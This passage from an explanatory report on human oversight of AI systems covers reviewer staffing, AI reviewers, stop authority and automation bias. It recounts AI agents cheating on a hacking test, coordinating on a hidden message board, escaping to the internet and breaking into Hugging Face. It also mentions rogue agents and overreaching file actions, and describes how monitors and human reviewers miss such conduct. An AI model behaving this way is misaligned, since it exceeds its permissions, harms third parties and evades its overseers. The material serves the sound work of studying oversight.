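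Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but the offline monitors would have missed one of the three incidents. This is some evidence for using live monitoring where an action could do serious damage. However, Anthropic built these monitors after the incidents, so the results may be a poor guide to how they would handle an unfamiliar problem.

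### How many reviewers the alerts require

How many people a team needs depends mostly on how often its monitor flags harmless sessions. Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, because harmless sessions are far more common. Only about 8% of the 1,089 alerts are real. At six minutes each, they take 109 hours to review. If a reviewer has six productive hours a day, the team needs 19 people on duty to review them all in a day.

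If the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions, the workload falls by more than four-fifths:

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | 999 | 100 |
| All alerts | 1,089 | 190 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 47% |
| Hours of review a day | 109 | 19 |
| Reviewers on duty | 19 | 4 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 10 |

The change probably helps the reviewers' attention too, since nearly half of what they open is now real.

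Catching more of the harm, by contrast, takes almost no extra staff time. A monitor that caught 99% of harmful sessions instead of 90% would add nine alerts a day, which take less than an hour to review. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to make the monitor less sensitive, but it then usually misses more harm. If its catch rate fell to 70%, the team would still need only a few reviewers, but the monitor would miss 30 harmful sessions a day instead of 10. A manager who looked only at the alert queue would see fewer alerts and could mistake this for an improvement.

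Reviewers also can't find the missed sessions by reading at random. In the original example, the 98,911 sessions without an alert contain ten harmful ones. Reviewers who read 1,000 of them a day would together spend 100 hours a day and find about one harmful session every ten days. Random samples are good for discovering new uses and common errors, but to find rare harm the team would do better to follow up complaints and examine risky actions more closely.

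Nineteen reviewers are also too few to fill a rota. If the system runs every day and people work five days a week, the retailer needs 27 reviewers before allowing for holidays, sickness or training. Real cases also take longer than false ones. If each of the 90 real cases takes half an hour, because the overseer has to look for a pattern as in the jacket case, the daily total rises to 145 hours and the team needs 25 people on duty.

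Before hiring more people, the team can do a lot by triaging alerts, or sorting them by urgency. A payment that hasn't gone out comes before one that has, and a possible injury comes before either. Alerts with the same cause should be grouped, so that one person investigates 26 late refunds as a single case. Reviewers should also be able to get a bad rule changed. If one faulty rule produces 400 of the 999 false alerts, fixing it saves 40 hours a day.

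When review still can't keep up, the organisation can slow the system down. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn by trial and error. Automated checks flagged faulty environments, but a person had to rule on each one, and problems were accumulating faster than the company could fix them. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. A retailer could similarly send fewer chats to its agent until the backlog clears. This is expensive, but if alerts go unread, the system is running without the oversight that the procedure requires.

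### Letting AI review the alerts

The obvious way to reduce the load is to have a second AI model review alerts before people see them. In 2024, Gipiškis and colleagues still considered it experimental to have a better-proven model flag a newer model's suspicious code for people. Companies now routinely use AI reviewers but don't always measure the right thing.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers on 19 compliance tasks and analysed 4,551 judgments. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as price, food and service. The researchers prepared one correct recommendation and one that failed one criterion, and always included a customer review that exposed the error. They also varied the assistant's account of its own work, from no account to a detailed one claiming that it had checked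 everything.

The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the account was. A confident account made them more likely to reject good work, rather than more likely to approve bad work, as many people worry it would. When the customer reviews had no label showing which restaurant they described, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came without an account and 60% of those with a detailed one.

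The five models differed widely. False rejections rose from 22% to 30% for one Claude model and from 26% to 37% for another, but from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen model. Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so a company couldn't filter out these mistakes by ignoring low-confidence answers.

Adding labels was a simple fix for part of the problem. Without them, the model's stated reason for about 60% of its false rejections was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labels eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's false rejection rate from 96% to 65%. The retailer could do the same by attaching the order number to every piece of evidence. Chen and colleagues also suggest removing or shortening the assistant's account before the reviewing model sees it.

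In the staffing example, such a reviewer could screen the monitor's alerts before they reach people. If it kept nearly all the real alerts and 39% of the false ones, people would still have about 480 cases a day, enough work for eight of them instead of 19. If it kept 60% of the false ones, there would be about 690 cases, enough work for 12. The reviewer would therefore reduce the staff needed, but by much less than one might expect from its near-perfect detection rate.

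The results may also overstate how well AI reviewers would do in practice. The models were always given the evidence of an error, whereas an overseer often has to find it, as in the jacket case. False alerts in a real queue have already misled one monitor and could well mislead another. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so we can't tell from the study whether the models were better or worse than human reviewers.

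How many false alarms a team should accept depends on how much harm a missed error would do. In the study, giving the models a detailed account removed the few remaining misses but added many false rejections. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. Wrong advice about combining two medicines would easily reach that threshold, but a wrong €60 refund might not.

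Sometimes AI review is the only realistic option. An AI agent carried out Anthropic's first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. The company found this set, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At six minutes per transcript, human review would have occupied about 700 people for a year.

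The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how often Claude would overlook an unknown one. The first search had also seemed adequate until the company prepared its records for an outsider.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that can investigate attacks "with minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. By the same date, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

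The company has some evidence that AI can do investigative work. It built an automated system to look for weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters and compared the results with the best human submissions to its public reward programme. The system matched or beat them in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. But a reported weakness is easier to verify than a decision to clear a suspect. A person can check that a reported flaw exists, but if an AI system closes an investigation because it found nothing, somebody would have to repeat part of the work to know whether it was right.

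### Which decisions to keep for people

One argument for delegating review is cost. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, made up 20–25%.

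The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, an undated guide that uses prices from July 2026. McKinsey describes the split as common for such agents but doesn't state how many banks it studied or how it measured the cost of oversight. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total cost. It would be unwise to base a budget on these percentages.

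Still, if the split is roughly right, many companies are trying to cut the wrong cost. Halving the review work would reduce this agent's variable costs by about 36%, compared with about 11% for halving the price of tokens. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler.

An agent can be a good investment even if oversight is expensive. McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. In its illustrative example of opening an account, the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. The same review rate would be unworkable for the system with 100,000 sessions a day, where reviewing even 10% would require 167 reviewers at six minutes a case.

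Pan argues that oversight should depend on the risk. A suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may need human judgment, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. He would consider the effect on the customer, the money at stake, how uncertain the case is and whether the bank can reverse the action. He also wants banks to collect evidence on whether each human checkpoint catches serious problems or only adds delay, although some checkpoints may have to stay for audit or accountability.

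Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the faulty training environments that its monitors had flagged. There are still reasons to keep people on consequential decisions. A customer whose account the retailer has closed needs someone who can hear an explanation that isn't in the log, make an exception and answer for the result. A second model reviewing the decision may also share the first one's blind spots, particularly if both come from the same developer.

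The retailer could sensibly let an AI reviewer gather evidence, group duplicate alerts and escalate any alert. The AI reviewer should be allowed to close only a much narrower set, perhaps those about refunds under €20, and a person should read a sample of the cases it closes. People would decide every case in which the agent had accused a customer of fraud, closed an account or given medical advice. If those cases made up 5% of the 1,089 daily alerts, there would be about 54 a day, which five reviewers could handle even at half an hour each.

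## Who is responsible for what, and who can stop the system?

Reserving a decision for people helps only if a specific person has to make it. If the retailer's agent starts refunding everyone who asks one Saturday night, someone on duty needs to know that stopping it is their job and have the power to do so. Even where Article 26 of the AI Act applies, it leaves the deployer to choose that person.

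### Six roles

A retailer with one refund agent has six roles to fill. This is one way to do it:

| Role | Duties | Can do without asking | Deputy | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System owner (head of online service) | Keeps a current list of the agent's uses, tools and limits; gets faults fixed; arranges a fallback | Restrict or stop the agent | Head of store service | Operations director |
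| Front-line overseer | Reviews alerts, corrects refunds, records reasons | Hold or reverse a refund, end a chat, pause all refunds for an hour | Another overseer on the shift | Shift supervisor |
| Shift supervisor | Runs the alert queue, decides escalated cases, makes sure every shift has cover | Suspend the agent for one task or altogether | A named senior overseer on each shift | Head of customer protection |
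| Technical investigator | Finds the cause, preserves the logs, deals with the vendor | Remove a tool or cancel the agent's login credentials | A second engineer | Head of IT security |
| Practice checker | Tests whether overseers and monitoring tools did what the procedure requires | Open any log and take findings straight to the executive | A trained colleague from finance | Accountable executive |
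| Accountable executive (chief risk officer) | Decides how much risk to accept, funds the team, settles disputes | Withdraw the agent, or approve its restart after a serious fault | Finance director | Chief executive and board |

The head of customer protection reports to the chief risk officer, so nobody between the overseer and the executive has a target for how many chats the agent closes.

Stop authority is the power to halt an AI system without first asking permission. All six of these people except the practice checker have it in some form. A practice checker who had it would be helping to run the system and then checking their own decisions.

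If an agent runs day and night, a supervisor who works 40 hours a week is absent for 128 of the week's 168 hours, so her deputies hold her authority to stop it about three-quarters of the time. They have that authority only if they can stop the agent without phoning her first.

A shop with eight employees can't fill six separate posts, so one person can be both overseer and supervisor, and an outside IT firm can investigate faults. But the practice checker should still be someone who doesn't review alerts, even if that means the bookkeeper does the job for an hour a week. Someone other than the system owner should also be able to stop the agent.

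### A stop that works on the night

The two preconditions for intervention in the Gaube framework are a good test of such a table. The first is that the overseer is able to act, which requires authority, willingness and, where several people share the job, coordination. A table can give an overseer authority, but it can't make her willing to use it. If her manager told her off last month for pausing refunds over a false alarm, she will probably hesitate to pause them again, even though she still has the authority on paper.

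The second precondition is that the action is feasible, which depends on the effort and cost, how urgent the case is, and what harm a mistaken intervention could do. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, controllers and supervisors have the authority to disable any malfunctioning system. Aircraft can't pause in mid-air, so disabling a system is feasible only because controllers can go back to manual procedures.

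The retailer needs an equivalent. If the agent is handling 3,000 chats on Saturday night and four workers are on duty, nobody will want to press a stop button that leaves 3,000 customers without an answer. A message promising a reply by Monday would make the button usable, and the system owner has to set up that message beforehand.

The stop button may also fail. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, has written about an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. An organisation therefore needs a second way to cut an agent off, such as cancelling its credentials, and should test both in drills.

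### Two overseers who rely on each other

When several people have the power to stop a system, each may leave oversight to the others. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two formally designated overseers in their hiring case. In that case, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for fit. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and the errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager decides whether each applicant's score is usable, a technician watches the results across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

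The hiring manager, the technician and the compliance officers could each leave a problem to the others. The manager can ignore a score but has no listed power to switch off the scoring. The technician and the compliance officers can stop it, but they can also just warn the others, and all of them act at their own discretion. Suppose the technician notices that scores for non-native speakers have fallen by ten points and warns compliance, which starts to consider whether the fall is unfair. The system would keep scoring applicants in the meantime, even though both had followed the procedure.

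Gaube and colleagues conclude that the roles need clearer definitions and accountability. One practical rule is that a single named person is responsible for each case, even after sending it to someone else, until the recipient accepts it. Under this rule, the technician would still be responsible for the case and would have to stop the scoring if the gap reached a threshold set in advance.

### Why the delivery owner needs company

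Another weakness in the hiring example is that the manager who oversees the scores is also responsible for filling jobs quickly, so her own results get worse whenever she sets a score aside and assesses the applicant herself.

The retailer's system owner has the same problem. Suppose that stopping the agent for a weekend would cost €8,000 in overtime, and there is a 10% chance that the fault is exposing customers' payment details, which would cost €200,000. The expected loss from carrying on is €20,000, so the retailer should stop the agent. But the overtime comes out of the owner's budget this month, while the €200,000 would probably come out of someone else's. Carrying on will also turn out fine nine times out of ten, so an honest owner can make the wrong decision without noticing any conflict of interest.

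She should still be able to stop the agent, because she often knows best what it is doing, but she shouldn't be able to prevent others from stopping it. The EU's Code of Practice suggests a similar division for AI developers. Under Measure 8.1, the executives who run research or products can be responsible for the risks these create, but support and monitoring should go to an executive who doesn't run them, such as a chief risk officer. A board committee or similar body oversees the arrangement.

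Giving more people the authority to stop the system may lead to more unnecessary stops. If 30 overseers each wrongly pause refunds for an hour once a year, the retailer loses at most 30 hours of refund processing, or about 0.3% of the year. That is tolerable for refunds, but similar interruptions could be unacceptable where stopping the system is itself dangerous, as with automated insulin delivery. Overseers there need narrower powers and a tested backup.

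### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Many looked for ways to cheat. They shared what they found on an improvised message board and reached the internet through flaws in an internal service for downloading software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

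The incident also raises questions about responsibility, because people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem well before the attack. The company's August 2026 technical report says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. The report mentions no response.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not say why, but a plausible reason is that behaviour that looked like hacking seemed normal because the agents were taking a hacking test.

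Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought down the software service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and over the next two days they took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known security holes. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or realise why it mattered that the agents were communicating, although the 27 June responders had known about the board for more than a week.

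OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Another security alert led staff to the agents' activity only on 19 July, and on 20 July they found evidence linking it to the break-in.

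OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents used a different flaw in July. But somebody would have had to decide whether to restart the tests and on what conditions. As it was, the tests resumed on 7 July while the leaders in charge of incident response did not know an important fact about them.

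This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI alone. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company, but they studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. METR states that OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope.

How OpenAI classified the problem may also have mattered. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later saw that misalignment had driven it, meaning that the models had resorted to strategies their developers did not intend. A security team can fix a vulnerability and rebuild a server, as OpenAI's did in early July, but alignment researchers are needed to find out why the agents kept looking for vulnerabilities.

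### New rules on response times and pausing

OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

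The new default probably matters more than the time limits. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who are unsure must pause the run.

Even if everyone met both limits, a pause could come an hour after the first sign of trouble. That would have been too slow to prevent the theft of credentials in the attack. A Hugging Face server exposed its internal settings at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and stolen credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later, by 05:04. But the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator access across several clusters of machines, so a pause in the first hour could have prevented most of the later damage.

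OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the monitoring on 27 June also worked. The alert reached people, who investigated it and correctly identified what the agents were doing. The company had no rule that made this finding a reason to stop. It is now writing severity levels that trigger escalation, and clarifying who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

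The incident occurred during internal evaluations of models with their usual safeguards reduced, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in products made such break-ins over 100 times less likely, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a retailer's refund agent will attack other systems. The organisational failures are much more relevant to other companies, because any company can have one shift dismiss a warning that the next shift needed to know about.

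The retailer could use four rules to guard against this:

1. An overseer who can't show within ten minutes that a serious alert is false pauses all refunds.
2. The supervisor then has 30 minutes to lift, narrow or extend the pause. If she doesn't answer, the pause continues beyond its usual hour.
3. A fault that appears twice in a month goes to the technical investigator with the earlier records attached, even if someone judged the first one harmless.
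4. After a full stop, the system owner can ask for a restart, but the investigator has to confirm the cause and the executive has to approve it.

The first two copy OpenAI's new default. The third would have shown the records from May and June to whoever dealt with the outage in July, and the fourth makes restarting harder than stopping. Putting the times in writing in advance matters more than exactly what they are.

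### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why organisations and the press so often blame operators like the on-call staff of 27 June. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

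One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

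Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Workers had also been testing valves under instructions that cut corners to save time and money. An inquiry that examined only the operators' actions would have left both problems in place.

The same thing can happen to someone whose whole job is to watch a machine. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. When Elish was writing, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. An overseer of AI agents is in a similar position if she has to approve hundreds of actions a day and is held responsible for each one.

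Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her article shows how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens. It still suggests a useful check on any assignment table, which is whether the person assigned each duty has the information, time and authority to carry it out. If the retailer's overseer has 30 seconds per refund and misses a fraudulent one, the person who set that limit should answer for it. That is one reason to name an accountable executive. Placing responsibility there also improves information about near misses, because overseers who expect to be blamed have a good reason to keep quiet about them.

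An overseer who had the means to act but neglected to is still at fault. Investigators can more easily distinguish her from one who lacked the means if the procedure recorded in advance what each overseer could see and was allowed to do.

### A central team or overseers in each product team

A company with several AI systems can put its overseers in one central team or in the teams that run each product. There is little direct evidence on which works better, so the choice depends mostly on argument.

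The strongest argument for a central team is that it can connect warnings that look minor on their own. At OpenAI, one group saw the message board in May, another found it in June, and the leaders handling the outage in July didn't know about it. OpenAI is now centralising its incident response, partly because such behaviour doesn't fall clearly under either safety or security. A central team also has no product deadlines and needs fewer people to provide constant cover. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. Five product teams each doing this separately would need 21 people, while a central team might manage with ten if serious alerts are rare.

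The best argument for embedding overseers is that they know how the work normally goes. In the air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as part of the controllers' continuous work. Controllers know the local airspace and can tell when a recommendation makes no sense, and each can immediately override the system in their own sector. An outsider who had to learn the airspace first would act too late. Likewise, someone who handles returns every day will notice that the agent has misread the policy on faulty goods, while a central reviewer may see only a polite chat and a refund that looks valid.

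A central oversight team tends to get alerts it doesn't understand and ask the product team whether they matter, so the decision falls to people with a deadline to meet. Overseers embedded in product teams tend to adopt their colleagues' goals, and they may not hear when another team has had the same problem.

For most companies, the sensible choice is to embed the overseers but have them report to a central head, who also sets their pay and promotion. The central team would keep one log of all alerts, write the stop rules and cover nights and weekends. A company with a single AI system doesn't have this choice but still needs the separate reporting line.

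### How OpenAI and Anthropic assign responsibility

OpenAI has two safety committees. It describes the first, the Safety Advisory Group, as an internal group of safety leaders from different functions. The group assesses what the company's most capable models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, oversees the Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on severe risks), and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The second, the Safety and Security Committee, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and provides independent oversight.

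Both committees reviewed the response to the Hugging Face incident. Neither is the kind of body that could have decided what to do about an alert on the night of 27 June, and the advisory group's role is to make recommendations. The new rules for paged staff matter more for that kind of decision.

OpenAI's leadership has shown that it will stop work on a large scale. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* reports that the company's halt to training in September 2026 was its second in three months, and that it expects it may have to pause again. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. But Robinson argues, in Tom's Hardware's summary of his essay, that OpenAI fixes problems only once they emerge,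 and that AI companies should learn from safety experts in fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. This is one former employee's view, but it is consistent with the pauses, which both followed incidents.

Anthropic gives more of the responsibility to one person, its responsible scaling officer, whose job is to make sure the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models. Having a single officer avoids the problem of two overseers who rely on each other. But a single officer depends heavily on other people to report what is going on, and needs a deputy as much as the retailer's supervisor does.

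Anthropic has also given dozens of people from its technical teams work in alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to join them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that a security incident had caused the delay.

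The company also plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing training an advanced model and using it in research to improve later models. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for models with increased capabilities. A waiting period makes the authority to stop a system easier to use, because the model starts out stopped and nobody has to interrupt a project already under way. Two weeks may be too short to find much, though. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the late-May observation and the day staff connected their agents to the break-in.

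## Why do reviewers miss errors or approve without looking?

The authority to stop a system is useless if the person who holds it never notices a problem. Reviewers often miss visible errors, usually for ordinary reasons. Checking takes effort and seldom finds a problem, and in many workplaces the person who checks least has the best performance figures.

### What researchers knew before language models

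Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider its human operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators who stop running the process by hand also lose the skill to do it, and they are most likely to need that skill when something unusual is going wrong.

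In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on the automation) from automation bias (adopting its advice without checking it independently). They explained both by how people allocate attention. A busy person looks less at whatever seems to be working, which is usually sensible. They found both effects in experts as well as novices, so hiring experienced staff doesn't eliminate the problem.

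Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments on how well people and AI perform together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are better at a task than the AI seem to know when to overrule it, while people who are worse at the task often overrule it at the wrong times.

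Oversight may still be worthwhile despite these results. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy on decisions where a person received the AI's advice, but an overseer's main job is to prevent serious errors. An organisation might accept slightly lower average accuracy in return for fewer of those errors.

### Automation bias and fluent output

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias produces two kinds of error: people follow wrong advice, and they miss problems that the automated aid didn't flag. The retailer's overseer might approve a €400 refund because the agent wrote in its summary that the kettle was faulty. She might also skip a chat in which the agent gave medical advice, because she took the lack of an alert from the monitor to mean that the chat was fine.

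Asking the AI to explain itself can increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found this effect, and other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the order record lets the overseer check the purchase date in seconds, but a paragraph on why the refund is fair mostly adds claims that she has to take on trust. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

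Language models add to the problem by removing some of the warning signs that older systems gave. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that a database with no matching record returns nothing, while a language model always returns something, even when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Uncertainty can also disappear as text passes from one document to the next, which Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call "uncertainty laundering" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. Suppose the agent guesses that a customer's parcel arrived damaged. The chat summary records the guess as "customer reports damage", and the supervisor's weekly report lists a damaged delivery. Each successive reader has less reason to question the claim because the wording no longer shows that it began as a guess.

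### When errors are rare

When errors are rare, approving everything is almost always correct. If three refunds in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all without looking is right 99.7% of the time and finishes sooner. Dismissing every alert is similarly accurate when most are false alarms. In the staffing example, only 8% of alerts were real, so a reviewer who dismissed them all would be right about 92% of the time.

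Kasneci and Kasneci argue that this habit grows with use because each satisfactory result makes people rely on the system a little more, whether or not the evidence justifies it, and severe failures may be too rare to correct them. Their argument includes no new data, but an experiment by Anthropic fits it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks for permission before running certain commands. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about these prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command.

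The study also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated classifier that can approve or block actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's figures allow a comparison of the two:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands (right-hand column), and the testers caught only six of them. An organisation that used people to back up an automated monitor, and assumed the two checks were independent, would have expected the testers to catch about 16.

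Testers also rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a loss of vigilance, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

The 13.6% figure warrants caution too. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default for several of its plans.

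Reviewers did much better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). People who had to approve an agent's actions as it worked each saw seven that went beyond what the agent should have done. They approved 96 of these 238 actions (40%) and stopped the rest. Reviewers may well be more alert when they meet seven bad actions instead of one, but the tasks and participants also differed between the experiments, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the number of bad actions.

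A second group in that experiment wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent to them for approval. The comparison doesn't prove that writing rules made them careless, because they saw only those cases. But a retailer that sets refund limits shouldn't assume that its overseers will look harder at the refunds sent to them for approval.

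### Too many prompts, with too little in them

People who have to answer hundreds of approval prompts look for ways to avoid them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to make a decision, and a few reports involved both problems.

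Giving reviewers more time wouldn't solve the second problem, which is that a prompt can leave out what they are being asked to approve. An agent might ask permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that starts a script. Approving it authorises whatever the script contains, but the prompt doesn't show the contents. The retailer's overseer would face the same problem if the agent asked to "run the end-of-day corrections" without mentioning that these included 200 refunds.

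One safeguard can also weaken another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that developers reviewed their agent's approval requests less closely if they also watched its output and interrupted when needed. This may be a reasonable way to divide attention, but an organisation that requires both watching and approval may be getting less than two full checks.

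### What an approval rate can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93% and called the habit of tuning out such prompts "approval fatigue".

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers aren't looking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 30, while a careless one who rejects 30 at random catches about one of them. Both approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate means little unless someone knows how many requests were bad.

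Comparing different kinds of request is more informative. The same company's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. Anthropic takes the contrast with smaller prompts as a sign that many users approve those by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with. They may reject one because they prefer another approach, while most single commands are routine.

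The rise from 93% to 97% is even harder to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The approval rate also excludes actions that users were never asked to approve, such as those in the quarter of interactive sessions that start with permission prompts turned off.

Software that learns from approvals can base its rules on a reviewer's fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the retailer's system stopped requesting approval for a type of refund after an overseer had approved it 20 times, it might be removing a check because she was tired.

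### Lost skills

Reviewers need to know what a good result looks like, and they usually learn this by doing the work. An overseer who handled returns for five years can tell that a refund is odd before she can say why. Her successor, who has only approved the agent's refunds, has had much less chance to develop that sense. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on knowledge work in which people who received fluent help from language models felt they understood a lot but learned the least.

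Replacing routine approval with a classifier could speed up this loss. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval when it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge actions in a session that has already gone badly, perhaps after weeks of approving nothing. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony. Auto mode can still be a reasonable choice, given how poorly the testers reviewed routine prompts, but a company can't count on users to keep reviewing actions as well as they did on the first day.

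### Targets, time and authority

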